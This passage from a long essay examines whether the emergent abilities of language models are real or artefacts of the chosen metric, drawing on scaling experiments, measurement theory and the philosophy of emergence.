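An ability with a threshold in loss therefore also has a threshold in model size, as long as the number of training tokens stays the same. Changing that number changes the threshold size. This fits the result that Meta's LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters outscored GPT-3 with 175 billion on MMLU after training on more and better-filtered text.

Wei and colleagues had already tried a similar axis in 2022. They plotted the MMLU scores of two DeepMind model families, Gopher and Chinchilla, against perplexity (the exponential of the loss) on a fixed collection of text. The curves looked much like the ones plotted against training compute, because perplexity and compute were closely correlated in these models. The researchers concluded that emergence probably depends on many correlated variables and that no single axis is enough to describe it.

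Using loss as the axis removes one kind of relativity, because among models trained on the same corpus, size and length of training can largely be ignored once the loss is known. But loss depends on the text and on how the tokenizer divides it. If two models predict the same text equally well, but one model's tokens are 25 percent longer on average, its loss per token is 25 percent higher, and a threshold of 2.2 for the other model becomes 2.75 for this one. The Zhipu and Tsinghua team acknowledge the problem and suggest testing all models on a public text, with a correction for vocabulary size.

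The vertical axis still needs a metric. The definition sets the score to exactly 0 above the threshold, which suits accuracy and the probability of the correct option. But the Brier score was changing in that range, although it was not yet better than guessing. So whether the curve is flat above the threshold still depends on the metric, and judging whether any movement is progress requires a baseline. The definition also drops the requirement that the rise be sudden, because *f* may increase arbitrarily slowly.

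### Easy and hard questions that cancel out

A jump is a stretch of flat scores followed by a sharp rise, but an average can stay flat while the individual scores in it change. In *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2024) looked for such changes by testing 56 language models on the 14,042 questions of MMLU. They also examined five BIG-Bench tasks.

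Their graded metric uses only *p*, the probability the model gives the correct option as a share of the total it gives all the listed options. The score is −(1 − *p*)², averaged over the questions, so 0 is perfect and a model that gives four options equal probability scores about −0.56. Unlike the ordinary Brier score, it does not change when a model moves probability from one wrong option to another. Under this metric, scores on MMLU and a BIG-Bench arithmetic task still rose sharply beyond a certain amount of training compute, while scores on a Persian question-answering test improved smoothly.

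Wu and Lo then grouped the questions by how well the models below that threshold had done on them. On the hardest questions, scores first fell as compute increased and then rose. On the easiest, they rose, fell, and rose again. Below the threshold the two trends roughly cancelled out. For example, if the score on the easy half of a test rises from −0.5 to −0.4 while the score on the hard half falls from −0.6 to −0.7, the average stays at −0.55. The average began to rise sharply when scores on the easy questions started rising for the second time, at about the point where scores on the hard questions were improving too.

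For the hard questions, Wu and Lo suggest that models first learn to solve a tempting wrong version of the problem. One MMLU question asks where heat does not flow from, according to the second law of thermodynamics. The correct answer is "cold to hot without external energy". Smaller models gave it an average probability of 0.18, against 0.29 for "hot to cold without external energy", which would be right if the question had no "not". The explanation doesn't fully account for even this example, since "cold to hot ever" also received 0.29 and is wrong in either version. For the easy questions, they point to double descent, a known pattern in which a network's test error falls, rises and falls again as the network grows.

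Part of the pattern may come from the sorting. Wu and Lo measured difficulty using the scores of models below the threshold, then plotted curves for those same models. If the smallest models spread their probability almost evenly, they do about equally well on every question. Somewhat larger models put more probability on particular answers, and the sorting places the questions where those answers happen to be right in the easy group and the others in the hard group. The two groups' scores would then diverge as models grew, and converge beyond the threshold, because those larger models weren't used in the sorting. Measuring difficulty with one set of models and plotting curves for another would show how much of the effect remains. Wu and Lo also chose the threshold by eye, and their metric, like the Brier score, can improve just because a model becomes less confident.

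A metric scores each answer and then combines the scores, usually by averaging. Partial credit changes only how each answer is scored, so a plateau can remain when averaging makes the two trends cancel out, whatever their cause. Plotting easy and hard questions separately may reveal changes that no graded average would show.

### Training the same model two hundred times

Most graphs of scores against scale have one point per model size, because training a large model even once is expensive. But every training run involves chance, because a random seed determines the model's initial parameters and the order of its training data. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small networks hundreds of times to find out how much the seed matters.

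In their main experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers to add numbers written with the digits in reverse order, with extra markers to help align them. The training examples had lengths of up to 35, and the test used length 40. They trained 200 models of each size, differing only in their seeds. At many sizes the runs formed two clusters, with some handling the longer sums well and others mostly failing. As the models got wider or deeper, more of the runs succeeded.

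A simplified example shows how this produces jumps. Suppose that a failed run scores 0 and a successful one scores 90, and that the chance of success rises steadily over four model sizes:

| Model size | Chance of success | Mean score over all runs | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 20% | 18 | 0 |
| Second | 40% | 36 | 0 |
| Third | 60% | 54 | 90 |
| Largest | 80% | 72 | 90 |

As models get larger, the mean score rises in a straight line, while the most common score jumps from 0 to 90. A researcher who trains one model of each size has a 54 percent chance of seeing a single jump with no later reversal. Another researcher using different seeds may see the jump at a different size.

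The real results resembled this. The most common accuracy rose sharply at a certain width or depth, while the mean rose more smoothly. The share of runs with more than 20 percent accuracy also grew gradually, except for a sudden increase between two and three layers. Some seeds gave a curve with a jump and others a nearly straight one. Zhao and colleagues note that reusing a seed at another model size does not make the two runs comparable, so even the points on a curve labelled with one seed are unrelated draws.

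They then checked whether exact match had created the clusters by replacing it with two measures that change continuously with the model's probabilities. One was the highest loss on any token in the answer, averaged over the test, and the other was the lowest probability the model gave to any correct token. The runs still fell into two groups under both measures.

These are severe measures, since one bad token outweighs all the good ones. Zhao and colleagues chose them because an average over all tokens would hide the errors, which are rare. A critic of emergence might reply that the average is the proper way to give partial credit, and that it might bring the clusters closer together. The distance between clusters always depends on the metric. But if no run falls between two levels under one metric, none will fall between the corresponding levels under any other metric that ranks the runs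 in the same order. To the extent that the middle is empty, the division into successes and failures does not depend on how a particular metric spaces the scores.

Zhao and colleagues locate a real threshold at the size where runs first succeed. In the smallest networks, no run managed the longer sums, and successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers or at two attention heads per layer (the units with which a transformer relates tokens to one another). On a similar counting task, networks with only one layer failed on longer sequences at every width. They interpret this threshold as the minimum capacity the task requires. It can lie well below the size at which most runs succeed, so a graph with one run per size may show the jump at a larger size than the threshold.

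### Large models and the form of the answer

Because training a large language model 200 times from scratch would cost too much, Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5, an openly available model from Alibaba, and reset the weights of its last attention layer and output layer to random values. They then continued training it on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions, with 80 different seeds.

When 10 percent of the mixture came from MMLU, the models with 500 million parameters split into two groups, one scoring near 0 percent on the MMLU test and the other 25 percent or more. With the same mixture, the models with 1.5 billion parameters consistently scored at about the level of guessing or higher. The smaller models' losses on the answers also split, and a statistical test rejected a distribution with a single peak (*p* < 0.001). In some settings, loss showed groups that accuracy did not, particularly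 among models that all scored close to 0 percent. This is the opposite of what the mirage argument would lead one to expect, since loss is a graded metric and accuracy is all-or-nothing.

The experiment repaired damaged models, so it is only indirect evidence about models trained from scratch, but it helps identify what the models in the upper group had learned. The lower group scored worse than guessing because its models did not choose a valid option. To go from 0 to 25 percent, they only needed to answer in the right form, without knowing any history or law.

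That casts some doubt on the MMLU threshold at a loss of 2.2. A model may gradually learn the facts before it learns to connect them with the letters A to D. Until then, the probability of the correct letter will stay at chance, so partial credit based on it won't measure partial knowledge of the subject. However, *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* reports that RACE, a reading test with a similar multiple-choice format, improved from the start in the same models, which is evidence against this explanation. The Zhipu and Tsinghua team attributed the difference to MMLU's greater difficulty. Unlike RACE, which supplies a passage containing the answer, MMLU requires the model to know it.

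A third experiment by Zhao and colleagues shows that even an average over many seeds can jump. They trained small networks to turn English statements into questions, using examples that fitted two rules. The correct rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, and the wrong one moves whichever auxiliary comes first. On test sentences where the two rules give different answers, the correct rule scores 100 percent and the wrong one 0. When Zhao and colleagues raised the share of training sentences that favour the correct rule to 10 percent, the mean over 80 seeds jumped from near 0 to about 80 percent. Most of the runs had switched to the correct rule, while some still followed the wrong one. This experiment varied the training data, not model size. With a fixed mixture of training sentences, three-layer networks clustered around 70 percent, while six-layer networks mostly scored 100 percent,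 with a few at 0.

### Sudden changes during a single training run

A network also changes during training, and researchers can measure it at many more points in training than the number of model sizes they can afford to train. The overall loss usually falls smoothly during training. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) describes a method called POLCA for finding sudden changes that this smooth curve doesn't show. POLCA splits the change in each token's loss into contributions from different directions in parameter space, and groups tokens whose contributions change in similar ways over training.

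Several groups corresponded to grammatical constructions. One consisted of places where the next word is "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Its loss along one direction changed suddenly, although the ordinary loss on the same tokens fell smoothly. Another pair of groups consisted of noun phrases that rename the noun before them and similar-looking phrases, such as items in a list. When the loss along a particular direction fell for one of these groups, it tended to rise by a smaller amount for the other. Grouping the tokens by their ordinary loss revealed breakthroughs only very early in training.

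However, any smooth curve can be written as the sum of two curves that jump in opposite directions at the same moment. The decomposition is therefore evidence of sudden learning only if there is an independent reason to think its directions are meaningful. The match with grammatical constructions is such a reason, since an arbitrary division would be unlikely to sort tokens by grammar.

Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, make a similar claim about a network with 3.6 million parameters that learned to write Shakespearean text one character at a time. They tracked the average length of its words, the number of correct and incorrect words, and the variety of its vocabulary. Several of these measures changed abruptly at the same point early in training, when fragments gave way to recognizable words, but the loss curves showed no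 transition. The change was visible when training steps were plotted on a linear axis, so it was not an artifact of logarithmic scaling.

Hong and Hong's count of correct words has the problem raised by Schaeffer and colleagues, although they present their statistics as continuous measures that avoid it. A word is correct only if every character is correct, so the count measures exact match over characters. Not all of their other measures share this weakness, but the word count changes abruptly while the loss changes smoothly, as the formula for exact match would predict.

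### When the loss jumps and the weights move gradually

In the cases so far, a smooth loss may hide an abrupt change in something else, but an abrupt change in loss can also hide a gradual change in something else. In one parity problem, for example, a network receives strings of random zeros and ones and must determine whether the number of ones in positions 2, 5 and 7 is odd, without being told which positions count.

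A predictor that has learned to use positions 2 and 5 but not position 7 is right only half the time, because the remaining digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and changing it reverses the answer. The best it can do is give each answer a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69, the same as a predictor that has learned nothing. Loss is a graded metric, but learning two of the three positions doesn't lower it here because the predictions don't improve.

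In 2022, Barak and colleagues trained networks on parity problems. One of their graphs, reproduced in Barak's Windows on Theory blog post *Emergent abilities and grokking*, shows the error and the loss both dropping abruptly. Over the same period, the network's weights (the parameters that determine how strongly it responds to each input) change more gradually for the input positions that determine the answer. A graded metric can therefore change abruptly, and an abrupt fall in the loss doesn't prove that anything inside the network changed abruptly.

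The post draws a parallel with grokking, which Power and colleagues discovered in networks that learn small algebraic problems. A network trained on modular division, for example, soon answers all its training examples correctly but does no better than chance on new ones. Much later in training, its accuracy on new examples rises sharply to 100%. Nanda and colleagues studied how a network that groks works internally and used their findings to derive progress measures, which track the solution's development before the test score improves.

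An internal quantity that changes gradually is not remarkable in itself. Training adjusts the parameters in many small steps, so most of them will change gradually whether or not the network is learning the task. The parity measure is informative because it follows the weights on the relevant positions, but a researcher must know which positions are relevant to construct it, and that is the solution to the problem. Windows on Theory raises the same difficulty for practical tasks, especially those that require reasoning: before anyone has solved such a task, people may not know how to break it into simpler parts whose progress they could predict.

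## Whether dependence on a metric makes a claim meaningless

In the parity problem, the loss drops abruptly while the relevant weights change more gradually. On addition problems, GPT-3's exact-match accuracy jumps while its edit distance improves steadily. Whether a change looks sudden depends so heavily on what researchers measure that a sceptic may doubt there is any fact about the models to argue over.

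### The sceptic's argument

Schaeffer and colleagues do not set out their reasoning in numbered steps, but it runs roughly as follows:

1. As the GPT-3 models grow, their scores on four-digit addition jump under exact match, while the same answers improve steadily under token edit distance.
2. If the jump were a real property of the model family on this task, it would appear under every reasonable metric.
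3. Token edit distance is a reasonable metric.
4. Therefore the jump is not a real property of the model family. It is a creation of the researcher who chose exact match.

The first premise is their experimental result. They state the second when explaining why they count metrics on BIG-Bench, and they take the third for granted. They draw the conclusion in their discussion section, where they qualify it with "may".

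The charge that claims of emergence are meaningless goes further than their paper by adding that if a jump comes only from the researcher's choice of metric, reporting it gives no information about the models.

### Does a real change show up under every metric?

Under the second premise, something is real only if different metrics agree on it. Realists about measurement give a good reason to find this plausible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, they argue that different procedures often give similar results because the procedures respond to the same facts. If ten thermometers show a fever, the patient probably has one, but if only one of the ten does, that thermometer is probably faulty.

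But this reasoning works only for instruments that measure the same quantity. In an online essay on the dispute, Niroula gives the example of boiling water, whose internal energy rises continuously with heating while its density changes suddenly. The contrast comes partly from switching the horizontal axis. Internal energy and average density both change continuously as the water turns to steam if we plot them against the heat supplied, and both jump at the boiling point if we plot them against temperature.

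Mass is a better example. If no steam escapes, water weighs the same before and after boiling, whichever axis we use. Weight is a reasonable metric, but we don't conclude from the unchanged weight that boiling is an illusion.

The sceptic will reply that weighing is not a reasonable way to detect boiling. That is true, but it changes the meaning of "reasonable" to "able to detect the change in question", and edit distance may not be reasonable in that sense. If the change is that models start getting whole sums right, average edit distance can miss it, because two models with the same average can differ fourfold in how many sums they get fully correct. The second premise is therefore false if "reasonable" covers any sensible measurement, and the third is doubtful if it covers only metrics that detect the change.

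A weaker version of the second premise is easier to defend. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats a claim of emergence as stronger if it survives a change of metric, along with checks on the prompts, the mix of questions and the model's internal mechanism. On this version, agreement between metrics is evidence for emergence but not a requirement. A jump that appears under many metrics is unlikely to come from a quirk of one of them, though a jump that appears under only one may still be a real change in what that metric measures.

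The conclusion has a problem of its own, because the score depends on the models' answers, even though the researcher chooses to count only fully correct ones. Exact match cannot rise from 1 to 80 percent on the same set of sums unless at least 79 percent of the answers change. This argument is weaker for multiple choice, because a tiny change in probability can alter which option ranks first. The same rise would still require at least 79 percent of the chosen options to change, but the probabilities behind them might barely move.

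### Three meanings of "emergent"

The claim that three-digit addition emerged in the GPT-3 family could mean that the score jumps under at least one metric, under every reasonable metric, or under exact match in particular.

Nearly any system that improves will show a jump under some metric, because scoring it as pass or fail against a fixed mark is enough to produce one. If "emergent" means only that some metric shows a jump, calling an ability emergent adds almost nothing to saying that it improves, and critics are right to call the term empty.

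If an ability counts as emergent only when it jumps under every reasonable metric, few abilities could qualify. Claiming that one does is still meaningful, because a single reasonable metric that improves steadily would refute the claim. Among the results so far, MMLU comes fairly close. Accuracy and the probability of the correct option rose above chance at the same training loss, although the Brier score was already improving before that.

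A claim about exact-match accuracy can be true or false. One such claim is that GPT-3's exact-match accuracy on three-digit addition stays below 10 percent up to 13 billion parameters and exceeds 50 percent at 175 billion. The reported scores of 1, 8 and 80 percent make this claim true, and different scores could have made it false.

Naming the metric also does not determine the result. The Zhipu and Tsinghua team found a long plateau in accuracy on MMLU but none on RACE. The metric and the models were the same, so the difference must come from the tasks and how the models learned them.

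The sceptical argument seems stronger than it is because sceptics switch between these meanings. The experiments with image-processing networks show that a researcher can easily find a metric that produces a jump, and the edit-distance results show how hard it is to find a jump that appears under every metric. Neither result refutes a claim of emergence under a specified metric.

### Relative, arbitrary and subjective

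A passenger walking forward in a train that is travelling at 50 metres per second might have a speed of 2 metres per second relative to the carriage and 52 relative to the ground. The question "how fast is she moving?" has no answer until someone names a frame of reference. This makes her speed relative but not subjective, since it does not depend on anyone's beliefs or tastes. An observer on the platform will agree that she is moving at 2 metres per second relative to the carriage.

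The choice of a frame of reference may be arbitrary if nobody has a reason to prefer one to another, but that does not make a body's speed in the chosen frame arbitrary. Suppes (1959), in *Measurement, Empirical Meaningfulness, and Three-Valued Logic*, quotes the mathematician Hermann Weyl as saying that only the motions of bodies relative to one another have objective meaning.

An accuracy of 80 percent under exact match is objective in the same way, and someone who prefers edit distance has to accept it too. This is true even if the choice of metric was arbitrary. The cutoff of 0.003 for reconstructed images was close to arbitrary, while someone who pays invoices has a reason to count only fully correct sums. But the share of images with an error below 0.003 is as much a fact as the share of correct sums.

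The comparison with speed is imperfect, because subtracting 50 converts the passenger's speed relative to the ground into her speed relative to the carriage, but no such formula converts a model's average edit distance into its exact-match score. Some changes of metric therefore resemble a change of reference frame, while others change what is being measured, and measurement theory helps to distinguish the two.

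### What a change of scale leaves intact

Scientists have called measurements meaningless before. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to consider whether it is possible to measure human sensation, such as the loudness of a sound. After years of debate its 19 members still disagreed. One argued that any law relating the strength of a sensation to the strength of its stimulus is "not merely false but is in fact meaningless" until someone explains what it means to add sensations.

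In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, the psychologist Stevens (1946) distinguished four kinds of measurement scale (nominal, ordinal, interval and ratio) by how much one can change the numbers while still using them for the same purpose. Later writers added absolute scales, which allow no changes.

| Scale | Permitted changes | Example | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Any one-to-one relabelling | Numbers on football shirts | Which items share a label |
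| Ordinal | Any strictly increasing function | Hardness of minerals | Order |
| Interval | Multiplying by a positive constant and adding a constant | Temperature in Celsius | Ratios of differences |
| Ratio | Multiplying by a positive constant | Mass | Ratios |
| Absolute | None | Counting | The numbers themselves |

Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, turned this into a definition: a numerical statement is meaningful if and only if its truth value stays the same under every permitted change of scale. Suppose the highest temperature was 100 degrees Fahrenheit yesterday and 110 today. The ratio is 1.10, but in Celsius the temperatures are 37.8 and 43.3, a ratio of 1.15. "Today's temperature is 1.10 times yesterday's" is therefore meaningless in this technical sense.

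Ratios of temperature differences, unlike ratios of temperatures, are the same in Fahrenheit and Celsius. If the temperature on three successive days is 60, 79 and 99 degrees Fahrenheit, the first rise is 0.95 times the second on either scale.

Suppes and Zinnes use "meaningless" in a milder sense than the sceptic does, because the speaker can repair the statement. They say that if someone specifies the Fahrenheit scale, a statement about the ratio of two temperatures becomes "unambiguously true or false". They add that it then describes the weather relative to a completely arbitrary choice of units.

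A sceptic can cite the encyclopedia article *Measurement and Measurement Theory*, which holds that science has little use for observational statements whose truth depends on the choice of scale, and is mainly concerned with what stays the same when the scale changes. This is a good reason to find out which parts of an emergence claim remain true under a change of scale, but it does not show that the other parts are meaningless.

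To apply the definition to a test score, we have to decide what the score measures. If it measures the number of correct answers out of 100, it is a count. Suppes and Zinnes place counting on an absolute scale, which permits no rescaling, and Suppes treats probability the same way. Any comparison between the numbers is therefore meaningful, including the statement that accuracy rose more from 8 to 80 percent than from 1 to 8 percent.

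If the score is meant to measure a model's skill at arithmetic, we can conclude less from the same number. It may show which of two models is more skilled, but the test doesn't show that going from 8 to 80 percent takes a larger gain in skill than going from 1 to 8. As a measure of skill, the score is at best ordinal, and Stevens notes that the linearity of an ordinal scale is "precisely the property which is open to question".

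"The share of correct sums jumped" is therefore a meaningful statement. "Arithmetic skill jumped" and "arithmetic skill improved gradually" are both meaningless unless someone specifies a scale for skill.

### "Gradual" depends on the scale as much as "sharp" does

If the score is only an ordinal measure of skill, any strictly increasing function of it is an equally good measure. The table applies two such functions, the cube root and the square, to GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition. If errors are independent and each digit is a token, the cube root is the accuracy per digit and the square is the chance of getting two sums in a row right.

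| Score (percent) | 6 billion parameters | 13 billion | 175 billion | Gain per doubling, 6 to 13 billion | Gain per doubling, 13 to 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube root | 22 | 43 | 93 | 19 | 13 |
| Original accuracy | 1 | 8 | 80 | 6 | 19 |
| Square | 0.01 | 0.64 | 64 | 0.6 | 17 |

All three versions rank the models in the same order, but they differ in how the gain per doubling of model size changes from the first interval to the second. The gain shrinks for the cube root, grows about threefold for the original accuracy, and grows about 30-fold for the square. The horizontal axis matters too. Per additional billion parameters, even the original accuracy's gain shrinks, from about 1 point in the first interval to 0.4 in the second.

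We can reshape any score in this way if it rises continuously and never stays level. Let *f*(*x*) be the score at scale *x*, where *x* may be the logarithm of model size. Since the score always rises, each value occurs at only one scale, and an inverse function *f*⁻¹ leads from the score back to that scale. Applying this function to the scores gives a straight line:

*f*⁻¹(*f*(*x*)) = *x*

Applying another increasing function *h* to the result gives a curve with the shape of *h*:

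*h*(*f*⁻¹(*f*(*x*))) = *h*(*x*)

We can choose *h* to be nearly flat up to some model size, very steep there and nearly flat again afterwards. Suppose four equally spaced models score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, which is a straight line. The increasing function *y*¹⁰/(*y*¹⁰ + (1 − *y*)¹⁰) turns these scores into about 0.00, 0.02, 0.98 and 1.00. No information is lost, because anyone could recover the original scores by inverting the function.

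Schaeffer and colleagues write that a researcher can create or remove an emergent ability by choosing the metric. By that reasoning, choosing edit distance creates the steady improvement just as much as choosing exact match creates the jump. Their argument therefore cannot show that the jump is an artefact of the metric while the steady improvement is a property of the models.

Every increasing change of scale also preserves the ranking of the models, any fall in the score before it rises, and the model size at which the score crosses a given level, provided we convert the level too. For example, of the three GPT-3 models, the one with 13 billion parameters is the smallest to exceed 5 percent accuracy. On the cube-root scale, 5 percent becomes about 37 percent, and the same model is the smallest to exceed it.

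Flat stretches also stay flat, because equal scores remain equal, but the scores must be exactly equal. The small GPT-3 models' scores on addition were not, as the logarithmic axis showed.

Applying an increasing function to a score can also narrow a real gap but not close it. An example of such a gap would be a score that went from 20 to 70 percent without taking any value in between. To find one, researchers would need to train many models of closely spaced sizes.

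Part of Wei and colleagues' definition for few-shot tasks still holds when we convert scores to a different scale. They required performance to be random up to a certain model scale and well above random after it. Whether a score is at or above the random baseline does not depend on the scoring scale, as long as we convert the baseline along with the scores. How far above it counts as "well above" does depend on the scoring scale, so whoever makes the claim has to name a level. Sharpness, which Schaeffer and colleagues took to be a defining property of emergent abilities, is not preserved when we convert the scores.

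### A new scale or a new quantity

Taking the cube root of a score changes only its scale. Replacing exact match with edit distance usually changes the quantity being measured, because exact match gives 0 both to an answer with one wrong digit and to an answer with five, so the edit distance can't be worked out from the exact-match score.

Suppose two models each answer 100 sums with five-digit results, and each digit is one token. The first model gets 30 sums completely right and every digit of the other 70 wrong, so it scores 30 percent under exact match, with an average edit distance of 3.5. The second model gets exactly one digit wrong in every answer, so it scores 0 percent, with an average distance of 1. The first model is better under exact match but worse under edit distance. An increasing change of scale cannot reverse a ranking like this, so the two metrics measure different things.

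In the simplified derivation by Schaeffer and colleagues, however, every token has the same independent chance of being right. If *d* is the expected number of wrong tokens in an answer of *L* tokens, then:

exact match ≈ (1 − *d*/*L*)^*L*

Under these assumptions, each average can be calculated from the other, so edit distance and exact match are two scales for the same quantity. The curve is sharp for exact match and gradual for edit distance, but neither shape gives more information about the models' skill.

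In real models, errors often occur together, and the two averages can vary separately. One can then jump while the other improves steadily, just as a child can suddenly gain weight while growing taller at a constant rate. The steady growth in height would not be evidence that the weight gain was unreal. So steady improvement on the other metric does not show that the jump in exact match is a mirage, whether the metrics are two scales for one quantity or measures of two quantities.

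Pass marks deserve more suspicion because they give the same result to a model that barely fails and one that fails badly. Applying a pass mark is therefore not a permitted change even for an ordinal scale. If a paper reports only which models passed, readers cannot recover the underlying curve, and a sceptic is right to ask for it.

### Are some scales privileged?

The sceptic's best reply is that some scales are better than others, and that log-probability, on which the loss is based, may be the natural one for language models. Log-probabilities add up, so the loss on a whole answer is the sum of the losses on its tokens, and training works by reducing this loss. Loss also follows simple power laws over many orders of magnitude. If log-probability is the natural scale, then a jump that disappears on it was never in the models.

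Physicists and philosophers have long argued about natural scales. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, Ernst Mach noticed in the 1890s that the liquids used in thermometers expand at different rates, and that the ratios between these rates are not constant. He concluded that there is no fact about which liquid expands uniformly with temperature until someone chooses a standard liquid. Henri Poincaré likewise thought that scientists judge two periods of time to be equal by preferring the simplest description, not by discovering a fact about nature.

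The appeal to scaling laws is an argument from simplicity, and Poincaré would say it shows only that loss is a convenient metric. Realists answer that if such choices were mere conventions, it would be hard to explain what scientists mean by measurement error or why newer methods are more accurate than older ones.

The example of temperature partly supports the realist. The absolute temperature scale does not depend on any particular liquid, and important laws are simple only on that scale. For example, the energy that an ideal black body radiates is proportional to the fourth power of its temperature only if we measure temperature from absolute zero. A well-tested theory can therefore give us a reason to prefer one scale to its rivals.

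Loss has a weaker claim to being the natural scale. The power laws describe average loss on ordinary text, and loss on a particular task need not follow them. For example, LaMDA's loss on phonetic transliteration had a kink, at least when plotted against the logarithm of model size. A sceptic who treats loss as the natural scale has to accept such a kink as a real change in the rate of progress.

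The argument also fails to support edit distance, the metric that made GPT-3's improvement look steady. A power law relating loss to model size is a straight line only when both are plotted on logarithmic axes. Suppose per-token accuracy rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and then from 0.9 to 0.99. Loss falls by a factor of about 6.6 in the first step and 10.5 in the second, so the second step is larger on the logarithmic axis that the scaling laws use. For a five-token answer, the expected number of wrong tokens falls by 2 in the first step and by only 0.45 in the second, so the second step is much smaller by edit distance.

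Loss is also closely connected to exact match. A model's probability of writing the whole correct answer is the product of its probabilities for each correct token, given the ones before it. For a single problem, therefore:

−log(probability of the whole answer) = total loss on the answer

If the total loss falls along a simple curve, the probability of a fully correct answer also follows a simple curve, though a steeper one, whether or not errors are independent. Loss may be more useful for understanding or forecasting the model, but the rise in the share of correct answers is still real.

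### Looking inside the model

One way to try to avoid choosing a metric is to define emergence by what happens inside the network. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, argues that the debates over metrics and loss thresholds miss what emergence is. In his view, abilities emerge from cooperative interactions among many simple units. The ability to recognise cats, for instance, belongs to the whole network, not to any single neuron or layer. But this is equally true of a small network that recognises cats, so the definition does not tell us which abilities appear only at a larger scale.

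*From Approximation to Emergence* offers a definition that does address scale. It calls an ability mechanistically emergent if the mechanism behind it is qualitatively different from the one in small models. Its proposed evidence is experiments in which disabling part of the network removes the ability and restoring that part brings it back.

Researchers still need a metric to tell whether the ability has gone, but they don't need to know whether the loss was sharp or gradual. They only need to see the score fall to the level of guessing and then recover. Any rescaling that keeps scores in the same order preserves both the fall and the recovery.

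## Emergence as a relative notion in philosophy and physics

Long before language models existed, philosophers noticed that whether a property counts as emergent depends on what the person asking already knows, or on what they compare the property with, but they drew different conclusions from this. Physicists study sudden changes that are, strictly speaking, smooth, and few of them regard those changes as illusions.

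### Relative to a theory

In 1948 the philosophers of science Hempel and Oppenheim examined the claim that some properties of a whole are emergent because nobody could have predicted them from its parts. Water was a standard example. Defenders of emergence held that nobody could have predicted its liquidity or transparency from hydrogen and oxygen, whereas its weight could be predicted by adding the weights of the parts.

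Hempel and Oppenheim argued that asking whether a property of a whole is emergent makes no sense until someone specifies what counts as a part. The volume of a brick wall is the sum of the volumes of its bricks, but not of its molecules. The answer also depends on which properties of the parts we may use to infer the property of the whole. If we may use all of them, nothing is emergent, because one of hydrogen's properties is that it forms a transparent liquid with oxygen. If we may use only the voltage of each battery in a circuit, and not the wiring between them, even the total voltage is emergent.

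Prediction also requires a theory. A solution of sarco-lactic acid rotates the plane of polarized light. Chemists can predict this if they know that the molecule contains a carbon atom with four different neighbours and know the law that one such atom makes a solution rotate the plane. The rotation is emergent relative to a theory without that law.

Hempel and Oppenheim therefore proposed defining emergence relative to a theory *T*, a definition of "part" and a class of attributes *G*. A characteristic of an object is emergent in this sense if we cannot use *T* to deduce it from the *G*-attributes of the object's parts.

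Hempel and Oppenheim concluded that emergence is "not an ontological trait inherent in some phenomena" but reflects the extent of our knowledge at a given time, so a property that is emergent today may not be tomorrow. The philosopher C. D. Broad had argued that chemists could learn the properties of a compound such as silver chloride only by studying samples of it. Hempel and Oppenheim countered with the example of Mendeleev, who in 1871 correctly predicted various properties of germanium and several of its compounds, 15 years before anyone discovered the element.

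Hempel and Oppenheim read "life is emergent" as shorthand for the claim that current physics and chemistry cannot explain certain biological phenomena from data about atoms and molecules. They did not conclude that claims of emergence are meaningless. The full claim is true or false, and whether a theory implies a result is a matter of logic, not opinion.

The statement can be trivially true, because biology uses terms that physics lacks, so no deduction from physics alone could reach a biological conclusion. Hempel and Oppenheim therefore required the theory to include all known laws that connect the two vocabularies. In Ernest Nagel's 1961 account of reduction, which became the traditional one, scientists likewise reduce one theory to another by deducing the first theory's claims from the second, together with definitions that link their terms.

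The 1948 definition can be applied to the dispute about metrics if we replace parts with smaller models. *G* is then the set of measurements that researchers have made on the smaller models. A researcher who has only these models' exact-match scores on 100 problems may have only zeros, while one who also has the probabilities of individual tokens, and a law for how these improve with scale, may be able to deduce the large model's score. The score is then emergent relative to the first set of measurements but not the second, and the two researchers do not contradict each other. This accounts for the unpredictability that Schaeffer and colleagues attribute to emergent abilities, but the definition does not include sharpness.

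### Relative to a method of calculation

In *Weak Emergence*, Bedau (1997) considered systems of small parts that change from one moment to the next according to a rule. He called a large-scale state of such a system weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rule and the external conditions, such as the starting state, but only by simulation, which means applying the rule step by step until the state appears.

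His simplest example is the Game of Life, devised by the mathematician John Conway and played on a grid of cells, each alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives only if two or three of them are. A square block of four living cells never changes. We can work this out without a simulation, because each cell has three living neighbours and no dead cell nearby has more than two. The R pentomino, a pattern of five cells, by contrast grows and scatters debris for 1,103 steps before settling into a stable state that just fits in a region of 51 by 109 cells. As far as anyone knew, the only way to find this out was to run the simulation.

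For Hempel and Oppenheim, emergence reflects the state of our knowledge. Bedau denies this for weak emergence. He argues that even a supernatural calculator would have to simulate the R pentomino, though she would do it faster than we can. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports Wilson's (2013) objection that a definition based on what one can derive has to be about knowledge.

The example gives the objection some force. Bedau's definition requires that no shorter derivation exist, but his evidence about the R pentomino is that nobody has found one. He has a proof only for the general case. Because one can build a universal computer inside the Game of Life, no algorithm can determine for every starting pattern whether it will eventually settle down. A particular pattern could still have a shorter derivation.

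Weak emergence is compatible with forecasting. In the Game of Life, most random starting patterns soon produce a glider, a group of five cells that travels across the grid. Bedau notes that one can run many starting patterns, measure how often a glider appears, and state the result as a law of probability. Researchers obtain scaling laws in a similar way, by fitting curves to results from models they have already trained. So an ability could be weakly emergent, in that nobody can derive it from the training algorithm without running the training, and still be easy to forecast from a fitted curve. It could also be weakly emergent in a small model, without any jump in performance as models get larger.

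### Relative to a comparison class

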